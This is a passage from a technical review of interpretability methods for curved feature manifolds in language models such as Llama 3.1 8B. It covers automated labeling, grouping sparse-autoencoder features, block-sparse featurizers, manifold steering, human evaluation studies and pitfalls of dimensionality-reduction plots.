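The remaining problem is the reader. "Llama sums Fourier features with base-ten periods at layer 18" is testable, but many auditors won't know what to test. "Llama understands months as numbers" is easy to read, but it is hard to say what would prove it wrong. A better version is:

*To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. If we copy the internal result into an addition problem, Llama should usually answer 14. It should make more mistakes when the sum is greater than 12. We have tested this only for counting forward, up to two years.*

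This version names the inputs, the intermediate result and the range, and includes two predictions that could fail. It leaves out the circles, which most auditors don't need. For those who do, the description can add that Llama keeps several remainders of the sum at once, including its last digit and whether the sum is odd or even. That claim can also be tested. When Feucht and colleagues deleted the two neurons for odd and even, probability moved from the correct month to the months next to it.

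The plain version should also state what the operation acts on. "Llama rotates a circle to add" is roughly right for the circle of last digits, but a reader who has seen the circle of months will probably picture that one.

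## Labeling curved features automatically

Researchers worked out most of the descriptions in the previous sections by hand, one structure at a time. Nobody could cover a whole model this way, because even the smallest dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained for a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B have 32,768 features. In practice, a language model writes the labels. For a curved feature, however, the examples that the labeling model reads lack much of what an auditor needs.

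### The standard pipeline

Bills and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they labeled neurons in GPT-2 XL. Other researchers have since adapted it to SAE features. It has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record how strongly the feature fires on each token.
2. Keep the passages on which it fires most strongly.
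3. Show these passages to a language model and ask what they have in common.
4. Score the answer by having a language model predict, from the label alone, where the feature fires.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the labeling step. In the first, which follows Bills and colleagues, the labeling model is given the five passages on which the feature fires most strongly, as lists of tokens with the strength for each, and completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". In the second, which follows Paulo and colleagues (2025), the model is given 20 passages as ordinary text, with marks around the words on which the feature fires.

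The scoring differs too. Bills and colleagues had a language model guess the feature's strength on each token and measured the correlation between the guesses and the true strengths. Paulo and colleagues ask for yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, the scoring model reads a mixture of passages on which the feature fires and random ones, and decides which of them fit the label. In *fuzzing*, it decides whether the label fits the particular words marked in a passage. The score in both cases is the balanced accuracy:

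$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing passages accepted}}{\text{all firing passages}} + \frac{\text{other passages rejected}}{\text{all other passages}}\right)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect label gives 1. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* that it is unclear how reliably one language model can predict another's activations. A low score may therefore result from the scoring model's errors rather than a bad label.

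### How the pipeline loses the curve

The pipeline handles each feature separately. On Goodfire's temperature curve, for example, cold weather and extreme heat have separate labels. The labeler had no access to the heat feature when it wrote the cold label, so even a perfect labeler could not have mentioned that the two share a scale. The problem is worse for years, because Bhalla and colleagues found that most SAEs trained on Llama's curve of years learn some features that carry information about the decade and others that fire on years with the same last digit. "Years ending in 7" could be an accurate label, but an auditor could not learn from any collection of such labels that 1957 lies close to 1958.

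Selecting the strongest passages removes more information, because they all come from near the peak of the tuning curve. Suppose a feature has a bell-shaped tuning curve that peaks at 20°F with a standard deviation of 10°F, and the text contains 1,000 readings spread evenly from −10°F to 50°F. The 20 strongest passages will all be within 0.6° of the peak. The feature still fires at about half its maximum strength 12° away, but none of the selected passages come from there. Real strengths also depend on the surrounding text, which would scatter the top passages more widely, though still around the peak.

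Finally, a label can score well despite this loss. Suppose a feature fires on outdoor temperatures from 0°F to 45°F and is labeled "outdoor temperature". Almost no random passages mention the temperature, so the scoring model rejects nearly all of them and the label's detection score is close to 1. If the comparison passages were all about temperatures above 45°F, the scoring model would wrongly accept every one, and the score would fall to 0.5. A label that is too narrow can also score well. "Temperatures below 32°F" scores 1 if the firing passages come from near the feature's peak, but only about 0.86 if they are spread evenly over the range. Anyone scoring labels for curves should therefore draw firing passages from all strengths and comparison passages from elsewhere on the same curve.

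Some existing scores are stricter. Bills and colleagues' method of guessing a strength for each token at least allows a label that includes a range to score better than one that doesn't. Boggust and colleagues also measure *clarity* by having a language model write new passages from the label and checking whether the feature fires on them. The label "outdoor temperature" would lose points on this measure for every passage about a heat wave.

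T-Tech documents the problem in real models. The team ran web text wrapped at 150 characters through Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They averaged the strength of each feature in publicly available SAEs at each position in the line, then selected the features whose averages varied most with position. One of the Llama features peaks near character 62 and one of the Gemma features near character 69. In both models, the peaks of the top 20 features are spread over almost the entire line, and the subspace that the selected features span closely reproduces the curve of average activations. The features evidently encode the position, but T-Tech found that their automated labels are "often plausible-sounding but still miss the actual role" the features play in tracking it.

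T-Tech shows that labels can miss this role but doesn't report how many do. Those labels may still correctly describe something else, because the team inserted the line breaks themselves, and a feature that tracks position in wrapped text may respond to other properties in ordinary text. A labeling model could easily miss the position, since it would have to count the characters since the last line break in every passage, and nothing prompts it to do so.

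### Grouping features before labeling

The obvious fix is to find all the features that belong to one curve and label them together. How hard this is depends on how the SAE has divided the curve. Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes. In *compact capture*, a few features span the subspace that holds the curve, and the same few fire at every point, so their strengths act as coordinates. In *shattering*, each feature fires on its own stretch of the curve and almost never with the others. In *dilution*, several features fire at each point, and neighboring points share some of them. The group then has many more features than the subspace has dimensions, often about ten times as many.

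Compact capture would suit an auditor best. The researchers prove that it is achievable if, among other conditions, the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary stays below

$$\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

where *k* is the dimension of the subspace. For a circle the limit is 1/3. No three directions in a plane can all meet it, because the standard definition treats opposite directions as similar, and some two of the three will always be within 60° of each other or of each other's opposites. The guarantee therefore lapses as soon as the SAE spends a third feature on the circle's plane. It also assumes an idealized encoder rather than the one that the SAE actually learns.

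The team trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The types differ mainly in how they keep most strengths at zero. A standard SAE penalizes all the strengths, while JumpReLU sets those below a threshold to zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths on each input, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch of inputs. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their features in nested groups of increasing size. For concepts such as temperature, age, color and formality, the researchers reconstructed each curve from a growing number of features, each time adding the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features passed the dimension of the subspace, so they conclude that current SAEs dilute their manifolds.

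Engels and colleagues found the weekday features by looking for similar directions, but features that belong to the same curve can point in very different directions. If twelve features are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbors point in similar directions, but those a quarter turn apart have a cosine similarity of 0 and opposite ones have −1. A method that links each feature to its neighbors could still recover the whole ring, which may be why the approach worked for weekdays. In compact capture, the few features that span the subspace may all be nearly at right angles to one another, so this method would miss them.

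Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features fire together. Raw counts would be misleading, because features can fire together for indirect reasons. For example, a feature for snow and one for ski resorts may often coincide only because both tend to fire alongside a feature for winter. To separate direct links from indirect ones, the team borrowed the *Ising model*, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if feature *i* fires on an input and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing the probability

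$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The numbers *h*ᵢ account for how often each feature fires overall. The *coupling* *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features after controlling for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together, negative if one tends not to fire when the other does, and zero if there is no direct link. In the winter example, the coupling between snow and ski resorts would be close to zero.

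The signs of the couplings also indicate the regime. Couplings within a group are mostly positive in compact capture, mostly negative in shattering, and mixed in dilution. The researchers summarize this by averaging the signs over all pairs in the group, but they don't specify the threshold that separates shattering from dilution. Suppose each of the twelve features around the circle has a positive coupling with its two neighbors and a negative one with the other nine. Of the 66 pairs, 12 are positive and 54 are negative, so the average is −0.64. This group counts as shattered with a threshold of 0.5, but as diluted with a threshold of 0.7.

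To form groups, the method ignores the couplings' signs and looks for sets of strongly coupled features. It then applies PCA to each set's strengths and keeps the sets in which a few directions hold most of the variance. The team compared the couplings with four other measures on features already known to belong to the curves for colors, days and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three curves most cleanly. Similarity of direction and correlation between strengths failed to separate them. The test was small, with only three features per curve, and it gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

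When the researchers ran the method on a whole BatchTopK dictionary, it recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias. It also found an unexpected group, which they describe as a manifold for epistemic uncertainty. Position on it reflects the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Few people would have thought to test for such a manifold. Its name is provisional, because the researchers steered Llama along the curves for temperature, age, years, colors and days but not along this one, and they present the method as a way to generate hypotheses.

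They also describe grouping after training as "possible but unreliable". When one feature responds to several things, its firing pattern mixes the signals of several groups. They expect clear groups in compact capture and in shattering, but not in dilution, which is the regime they found in Llama. They advise treating the method as a workaround until better tools exist.

Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs and found that individual features agreed little across them, either in direction or in where they fired on random text. Agreement was strong when they compared only the points on one manifold. A label for the group of features should therefore be more likely to still apply after a change of SAE than labels for individual features.

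Their method produces the group but has no step for naming it. A natural next step would be to project activations onto the group's subspace, which preserved the shape best of the views the researchers compared. A script could then pick passages at even intervals along the curve, and the labeling model could be prompted to name the variable that changes from one passage to the next, instead of what the passages have in common, as in the standard prompt.

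### Learning subspaces directly

The alternative is to avoid splitting the curve in the first place. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the SAE with a *block-sparse featurizer*, whose dictionary entries are small groups of directions, or *blocks*. Each block spans a subspace, and the featurizer rebuilds an activation from a few of them:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

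Here *D*_g contains the *b* directions of block *g*, *z*_g contains *b* numbers that give a position within the block, and *S* is the set of active blocks. In the simplest version, these are the *k* blocks for which the length of *z*_g is greatest. The limit applies only to the number of blocks, so inside an active block every coordinate can be in use. The coordinates can also be negative, which an SAE's strengths cannot. Two SAE directions with no negative strengths can reach only the wedge between them, while a block with two directions covers the whole plane. (Goodfire, whose researchers developed both this method and the grouping method, sells interpretability tools.)

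The team first tested the method on artificial activations, each the sum of a few known shapes. Three versions of the featurizer recovered each shape's contribution with an average R² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an SAE. The mixture of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues use to fit regions reached only 0.38. It assumes that each activation comes from one region, while these activations are sums of several shapes. When the researchers added the regions' contributions instead of averaging them, the mixture's score rose to 0.88. The test data exactly match the assumption behind block-sparse featurizers, so the featurizers' advantage may be smaller on real activations.

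For real activations there are no true shapes to compare with, so the team measured how many bits it takes to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. Part of the cost is the list of active dictionary entries. With 10,000 blocks of three directions each and 20 blocks active, listing them takes

$$\log_2\binom{10000}{20} \approx 205 \text{ bits}$$

An SAE with the same 30,000 directions and 60 active features needs about 620 bits to list which features are active, because any combination of 60 is possible. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the total description was shortest with two to four directions per block.

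The team also gave the blocks up to 16 directions and measured how many the blocks used with the *stable rank*, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. The average stable rank leveled off at about three, and the team concludes that visual concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. They suggest this number may reflect the three-dimensional scenes in the images.

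A label that quotes this figure should specify the kind of dimension, as a block for curves in InceptionV1 illustrates. InceptionV1, an older image classifier from Google, has a well-known set of neurons called *curve detectors*, each of which responds to curved lines at particular orientations. SAE features fill some gaps between the neurons but still divide the orientations into narrow wedges, while a single block covered all of them. As a curve in the image turns through a full circle, the block's output circles once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These three components account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

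If each plane's variance is split equally between its two directions, the strongest direction has 29.5% of the total, which gives a stable rank of 3.4. But the three planes together span six dimensions and still leave out 11% of the variance. The intrinsic dimension is one, so an auditor would be wrong to take the stable rank to mean that about three things vary.

Earlier researchers had noticed that some curve neurons respond the same way to a curve after it is rotated by 180°. Fel and colleagues explain that these neurons respond to the component that winds twice, which has the same value at both orientations. Someone who labeled such a neuron in isolation might reasonably call it a detector of two unrelated curves.

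A block gives two readings, while an SAE feature gives only one. The length of *z*_g shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction and size together show where the input lies on the concept. The choice of axes is arbitrary, as it is for the local directions in a mixture model's region, so the researchers apply PCA to the block's output before reading it. They then color each patch of an image by its position in the block. For example, a single block for the face gives a rabbit's nose and eyes different colors.

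None of this puts the concept into words. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun could name the variable in one case because they controlled it. They rendered twelve 3D objects while moving a simulated sun, and looked for blocks whose output changed with the lighting in the same way for every object. One block tracked brightness and another tracked the volume of shadow. Elsewhere, they show pictures instead of naming the variable. For blocks in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, they fitted a grid to the block's activations, set the block to each point in turn and generated an image at each one. One grid shows hats and another shows cups of coffee. Across the hats, the brim angle, crown shape and orientation change smoothly.

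A grid like this shows which variations are close together and roughly how far they extend, without anyone naming them. But it has no units, and its axes don't correspond to separate properties, so an auditor can't say "further right means a wider brim". A flat grid also leaves out some of the variation in a block with more than two dimensions. For a language model, the equivalent would be a series of passages or completions, which takes much longer to read than a page of pictures. Fel and colleagues also suspect that block sparsity would be the wrong assumption for language, just as a single direction is the wrong assumption for a manifold, so it isn't clear that the method suits language models.

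### Richer label formats

Even if a pipeline finds the right group, the label format must be able to record the order of the values, the range each part covers, and how to read a position. Most current alternatives to a short phrase were designed for other purposes, and they vary in how well they support these three things.

PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, gives each feature five descriptions. It samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% by the feature's average strength, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model label each cluster from its 20 strongest passages. To score a description, the researchers have a language model write text that fits it, then measure how well the feature's strength separates this text from other text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64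 for the single labels of Bills and colleagues.

That comparison favors PRISM because it sets the best of five descriptions against a single one. The five averaged 0.65. When the researchers gave each neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of those also scored 0.65. On SAE features, the best description scored only 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma.

Five descriptions could cover five parts of a range, but PRISM doesn't order them, give their boundaries, or provide a way to read a position on the range. Because all the passages come from the top 1%, the edges of the range are likely to be missing. PRISM also measures how similar the five descriptions are and treats low similarity as a sign that the feature has several meanings, so "hard frost" and "mild autumn afternoon" could count as different meanings even though they are points on one temperature scale.

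Boggust and colleagues replace free text with a small formal language, the *semantic regex*. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches the forms of a word, and a *field* matches a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". These parts can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, made optional, or limited to a given context. In automated tests, semantic regexes scored about as well as ordinary labels. They were also much shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for the method based on Paulo and colleagues. They were more repeatable too. Given different samples of passages for the same feature, the labeling model produced an identical semantic regex 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the method based on Bills and colleagues and 0% for the one based on Paulo and colleagues.

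The language has no notation for a scale. The order of its parts represents word order in a text, and its only quantifier means "zero or one". A field can contain any phrase, so someone could write `[:field temperature below 45°F:]`, but the range would depend on how a reader interprets the phrase. The language also can't express how strongly a feature fires, so it gives no position. Its repeatability could still help group features. If the cold and heat features were both labeled `[:field temperature:]`, a script could match them, although the label wouldn't show how they differ.

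Another approach is to improve how the label is found. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a language model to propose several labels for a feature and test them against each other. For each label, the model writes 12 passages that should make the feature fire and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the target model, and computes seven scores. It then revises the labels where they scored worst. The original label for one Gemma feature described knowledge of technology and troubleshooting but missed that the text was in informal French, which the revised labels added.

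A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates alone don't show that the revisions are better. The agent made up to four revisions, and if four revisions and the original were all equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example does seem to be a real improvement, however.

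The output is still a phrase, or several competing phrases if the agent decides that the feature has more than one meaning. Like PRISM's similarity measure, this step could split one scale into separate concepts. But the agent can write its own passages and run code, so someone could instruct it to vary the temperature from 0°F to 110°F in otherwise identical sentences and record the tuning curve. It could then report each feature's range and peak and, for several features, their order and a rule for reading a position. Of the approaches here, this seems the easiest to extend to curves, because the agent only needs new instructions.

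Some tools produce text for each activation instead of a fixed label for each feature. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. A *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into a written description, from which a second network tries to rebuild the activation. Both can express a position on the curve, since the text can give a temperature. The autoencoder's rebuilding step also rewards precision, because "cold" fits both 10°F and 30°F and so doesn't determine which point the second network should produce. However, neither tool directly shows the order or range of the whole curve, so an auditor would have to collect descriptions for many activations and arrange them. The text may also be a guess based on other information in the activation, such as a mention of snow, so it would be worth checking whether the stated temperature changes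 to match when an activation is moved along the curve.

### A label record for the temperature curve

A single phrase can't cover all of this, so a short structured record is probably the practical solution. The example below takes its layer, sentence, open shape and general effect of steering from Bhalla and colleagues, and its labels for the two ends are shortened from Goodfire's. All the other entries, including every number for a range, peak or error, are invented to show the format.

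| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Location | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19, last token of "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" |
| Variable and unit | Outdoor air temperature, in °F |
| Range tested | 0 to 110 |
| Shape | Open curve from cold to hot; the ends do not meet |
| Regions, in order | Cold weather (fires from 0 to 50, peak 20); mild weather (30 to 85, peak 60); extreme heat (70 to 110, peak 100) |
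| Reading a position | Average the peaks, weighted by strength; typical error 5° on new sentences |
| Scale | Ten degrees cover about twice the distance below freezing as above it |
| Effect of moving along it | After "which is", the likely next word changes from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "hot" |
| Operations | Unknown |
| Possible confusions | Season; the test sentences do not separate it from temperature |
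| Not tested | Celsius, body temperature, cooking, "hot" as slang |

Suppose an auditor finds the cold and mild features firing with equal strength. The weighted average of their peaks is 40°F, so the text is probably about a chilly day. With only Goodfire's label for the cold end, the auditor would know that the text had something to do with cold weather.

A script can fill in most of the record without a language model, using sentences with known temperatures to measure the tuning curves, the ranges, the reading error and the distances. A language model is needed to propose the variable, list what else might vary with it, and write the test sentences. The list of possible confusions is probably the hardest entry to automate, because the labeling model has to identify a variable that its own sentences failed to separate from the proposed one.

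## Checking that a description is true and that people can use it

A record like the one for the temperature curve may be wrong about the model, or it may be right but of no use to someone who didn't write it. These failures need separate tests, because checking thousands of labels against activations with a script doesn't show that anyone would understand them, and people can find a false label clear.

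### Predicting the position

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common test of a label is to show raters the inputs that make a unit fire most strongly and count how many fit the label. A stricter test also counts the inputs that fit the label but don't make the unit fire. Both tests, like the standard scores for automated labels, can miss a label that is wrong about where an input lies on a curve.

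Here is an invented example. Suppose a model has a circle for the time of year. Someone fits it on texts from northern Europe, with January at 0° and July at 180°, and labels it "month of the year". They then try the label on five new passages:

| Passage (invented) | Active? | Position predicted from the label | Measured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| January in Oslo | Yes | 0° | 5° |
| April in Oslo | Yes | 90° | 80° |
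| January in Sydney | Yes | 0° | 170° |
| April in Sydney | Yes | 90° | 265° |
| A recipe for lentil soup | No | None | None |

The label correctly predicts when the structure is active in all five cases. To score the positions, we can compare the average error with 90°, the average error from guessing at random on a circle:

$$\text{position score} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean error}}{90^\circ}$$

The errors are 5°, 10°, 170° and 175°. They average 90°, so the label scores 0, no better than guessing. In this example the circle represents the season, and the two cities' seasons are half a year apart. The label "season, counted from midwinter" predicts 180° and 270° for the Sydney passages. Its mean error is 7.5° and its score is 0.92. For an open curve, the natural baseline is always guessing the middle value.

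"Month of the year" would also have scored 0.92 if the tester had used only the Oslo passages, so testing on held-out passages from the same source isn't enough. The next check is to keep the value the same while changing the wording, language, unit and subject of the text. For temperature, "40°F" and "just above 4°C" should map to nearly the same point on the manifold.

It also matters whether the prompt requires the concept as an answer. In questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", Gupta and colleagues found that the seven day names together received 74% of Llama's next-token probability. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they received 2% at the point where the researchers read the activation. The researchers based their main tests on the sentences because a prompt that requires a weekday may itself force seven separate answers. They then repeated the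 measurements on the questions to see whether this choice affected the result.

### Steering along the curve

The third check is to move the activation along the structure and see whether the outputs pass through the values the description predicts. Replacing one value with another, as in the character-count experiment, tests only the endpoints. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the path between them in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, the paper behind Goodfire's weekday demonstration.

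In four of their tasks, they asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the layer 28 activations over questions with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve, which they call the *behavior manifold*, to the model's outputs in the same way. Each point on it is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one for everything else.

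They then compared two routes from a starting activation *h*₀ to a target *h*₁:

$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad\qquad \text{along the curve: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here *t* runs from 0 to 1, *u*₀ and *u*₁ are the coordinates of the two endpoints on the curve, and *s* turns a coordinate into an activation. For every pair of values, the researchers tried 50 points along each route and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

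As in Goodfire's demonstration, the outputs went through the days in order along the curve but not on the straight route. The other three tasks showed the same contrast. To measure it, the researchers took the distance from each output *p* to the closest point *q* on the behavior manifold,

$$d(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

and accumulated it along the route. A low total means that the outputs resemble ones that the model gives without interference.

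They also ran the test backward. They started from a path along the behavior manifold, used an optimizer to find activations that would produce the outputs along that path, and measured how closely those activations followed the activation curve.

| Task | Departure from natural outputs, along the curve | The same, straight route | Match of the optimized route with the curve (R²) | Match of a straight line with the curve (R²) |
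|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curve reduced the departure by a factor of about 2.8 on average. The results were weakest for ages, where the outputs' departure was still large and the optimized route followed the curve only loosely.

Two further tasks used surfaces, a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points and gave the model a long random walk among them, from which it could learn the layout. On the grid, they could steer the predicted position up or down without moving it sideways, and sideways without moving it up or down. The last task used a small network that predicts the next frame in a video of a car in a valley. Steering along the network's curve of positions made the car climb smoothly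 in the predicted frames. Steering in a straight line produced a blurred car, which then jumped to its destination.

### What a match proves

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that distance along the activation curve correlated with distance along the behavior manifold, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distance between activations correlated less strongly, from 0.89 for weekdays down to 0.36 for ages. They conclude that the two curves reflect the same underlying arrangement of the concept.

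The correlations alone are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the values when they fitted the curves. For example, a model might store the 26 letters as unrelated codes, all equally far apart, and always name one letter with near certainty. A curve through the codes in alphabetical order would have 25 roughly equal steps, and so would a curve through the outputs. Distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly, and straight-line distances would hardly correlate with them, even though neither space represented alphabetical order.

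Llama is probably not like this, at least for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest of the 360 possible closed tours through the seven weekday averages visits them in calendar order. This check doesn't assume the order in advance, so it is worth running before fitting a curve.

The steering results have a milder version of the same problem. A curve through the weekday averages has to pass through or near Tuesday and Wednesday on its way from Monday to Thursday, so those days should be expected in the output. One useful control would be to steer along a curve that visits the days in a shuffled order. Another would be to leave out a value when fitting the curve. If a researcher fits the curve of ages without 40 and the point between 39 and 41 still produces "40", the curve has predicted a value that wasn't used to fit it.

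In the car task, the reported correlation of 0.99 is even less informative. The researchers computed the "output" probabilities for position from the distances between the activation and the average activation for each position, so the two curves were bound to be similar. The predicted frames are better evidence because the network produced them itself.

The experiments show that layer 28 activations control the answer and that moving them along the curve disturbs the output less than moving them in a straight line. This is useful for interventions, but it does not show that Llama computes with the curve. Layer 28 comes well after layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds days and months as ordinary numbers.

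Smooth steering at a late layer also doesn't show that the points between the values mean anything, since steering the weekdays in an early layer changed the output in steps. Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. The effect was smaller at the seven days than anywhere between them, and the regions of small effect extended outward from the circle like spokes. Earlier research had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in such regions, so Llama may rarely produce activations between the days. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how reliable a sign of this the small effect is.

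Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that in their language tasks the answer is a value of the concept, which makes the shape of the outputs easy to see. They have not tried concepts such as refusal or flattery, which affect whole passages, and they steered only final answers, not intermediate quantities. Their method also relies on knowing how the values relate to each other. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the activation manifold from data instead, but still uses their behavior manifold to judge the results.

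### Experiments with human readers

A description that passes all these checks may still be unusable. One way to test this is to have people operate the structure. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed participants two images or two line charts made by the same model. Participants tried to make the first match the second by moving sliders, each tied to one of the model's internal variables. In the main comparison, a match meant 90% agreement, and participants could skip a problem after 30 seconds. The researchers expected people who understood the sliders to finish more often and with less trial and error.

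Testing the method required models whose clarity was already known. One model had five variables with plain meanings, such as size and rotation. Another was an ordinary autoencoder, whose variables mix such properties. Participants (15 for each dataset) solved 75% of the image problems with the clear model and 15% with the autoencoder. For the line charts, they solved 83% and 34%. These are small models from 2021, so we can learn little about current models from them, but the same study design can be used to test current models.

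The researchers compared it with a simpler task, in which participants saw sample pictures and guessed whether one variable was low, medium or high. This task did not reliably separate the models, since participants could match pictures by eye without understanding the variable. In one version with line charts, the autoencoder scored higher (81% correct against 65%), although the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. For rotation and phase, which are periodic, accuracy with the clear model fell to about 33%, which is chance, because a "low" value near 0° looks the same as a "high" value near 360°. Questions about high and low values are therefore unsuitable for testing descriptions of circles.

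In a follow-up with handwritten digits, 10 participants thought aloud as they worked. When they understood the sliders, they knew which one to move and in which direction, but otherwise many nudged each slider until the agreement percentage stopped rising. A high completion rate can therefore overstate understanding, so the number of wasted movements is worth recording too.

The sliders had no written descriptions, so the experiment measured the models, not descriptions of them. A similar experiment on a language model could tie a slider to the position on a curve, show the resulting output, and give each group a different description of the slider. Ross and colleagues expect that adapting the method to text would require some changes, including a new measure of how close two outputs are.

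More recent studies ask people to predict when a feature fires. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the usual format. Participants see images on which a feature fires strongly or weakly, then choose which of two new images makes the feature fire more strongly. The researchers replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the feature's range, which carry almost no information. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. Apparently they could work out what the feature did not respond to and eliminate one choice.

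Colin and colleagues then had participants click on the part of a new image where the feature should fire, or describe the feature in their own words. They analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people on SAE features from six image models. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for the best model and 71 for DINOv2, which came last. Yet participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, so asking readers whether a description makes sense is a poor substitute for testing whether they can use it.

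Studies of text labels are smaller. For *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each read labels for 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activated each feature. They averaged 43.67 correct answers with that paper's labels and 31.67 with labels from activation oracles, while guessing would average 25. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a task closer to an auditor's work. It gave 32 volunteers descriptions of how a model's behavior changed, 18 in all, to help them tell texts from early in training from later ones. One description based on SAE features raised accuracy by 52%, but the paper concludes that such features are "much harder for users to use on a downstream task" than one would expect from how interesting they seem. The 277 responses averaged only about 15 per description, so the figures for individual descriptions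 are rough.

Human ratings are noisy and expensive, so in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) combine them with a statistical method that needs about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. They also test labels on all inputs, not only those that activate the neuron most strongly.

Other researchers avoid large human studies. *DECODE* (2026) presents a tool that helps people find out why an automated label failed, and evaluates it through case studies with three interpretability researchers. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares pictures with text as explanations of image features, but uses GPT-5.6-Terra instead of people to predict which of two images activates the feature more. People might not rank the formats the same way. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues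 (2026) found that the standard automatic measures for image SAEs correlated neither with each other nor with a score based on a language model's predictions.

### Misreading plots and summaries

Researchers usually present a manifold as a plot in two or three dimensions, and a plot can mislead a careful reader. Take this closed curve in four dimensions:

$$\gamma(\theta) = (\sin\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \sin 3\theta,\ \cos\theta)$$

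At 0° and at 180° the first three coordinates are all zero, so a three-dimensional plot of them shows the curve crossing itself. The two points are far apart in the fourth coordinate, at 1 and −1. An auditor who saw only the plot might wrongly conclude that the model represents two opposite values identically.

Projection can also create apparent clusters. If a viewer sees a circle of evenly spaced points edge-on, a third of the points fall within the outer 13% of its width and look like a clump at each end.

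PCA plots do have one reliable property. If *P* is the projection and the plot doesn't rescale its axes, then

$$\lVert P(x) - P(y) \rVert \le \lVert x - y \rVert$$

Two points can look closer together in the plot than they are, but never farther apart. Points separated by a gap in the plot are therefore also separated in the full space, but a crossing or an overlap needs to be checked there. A plot for auditors should include the share of the variance it shows and the true distance wherever the curve seems to meet itself.

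Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep neighbors together on a flat page, come with no such guarantee. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites earlier research finding that t-SNE is good at revealing clusters but usually fails to reveal manifolds. In an example from *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), clusters that look well defined are artifacts of UMAP. Rerunning the method doesn't always expose the problem, because on some data the layout reflects noise yet is extremely stable.

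*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed published research and found that people commonly interpret the distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve those distances. Someone making this mistake on a plot with a cluster for each day of the week would infer which days the model represents most similarly from distances that may mean nothing.

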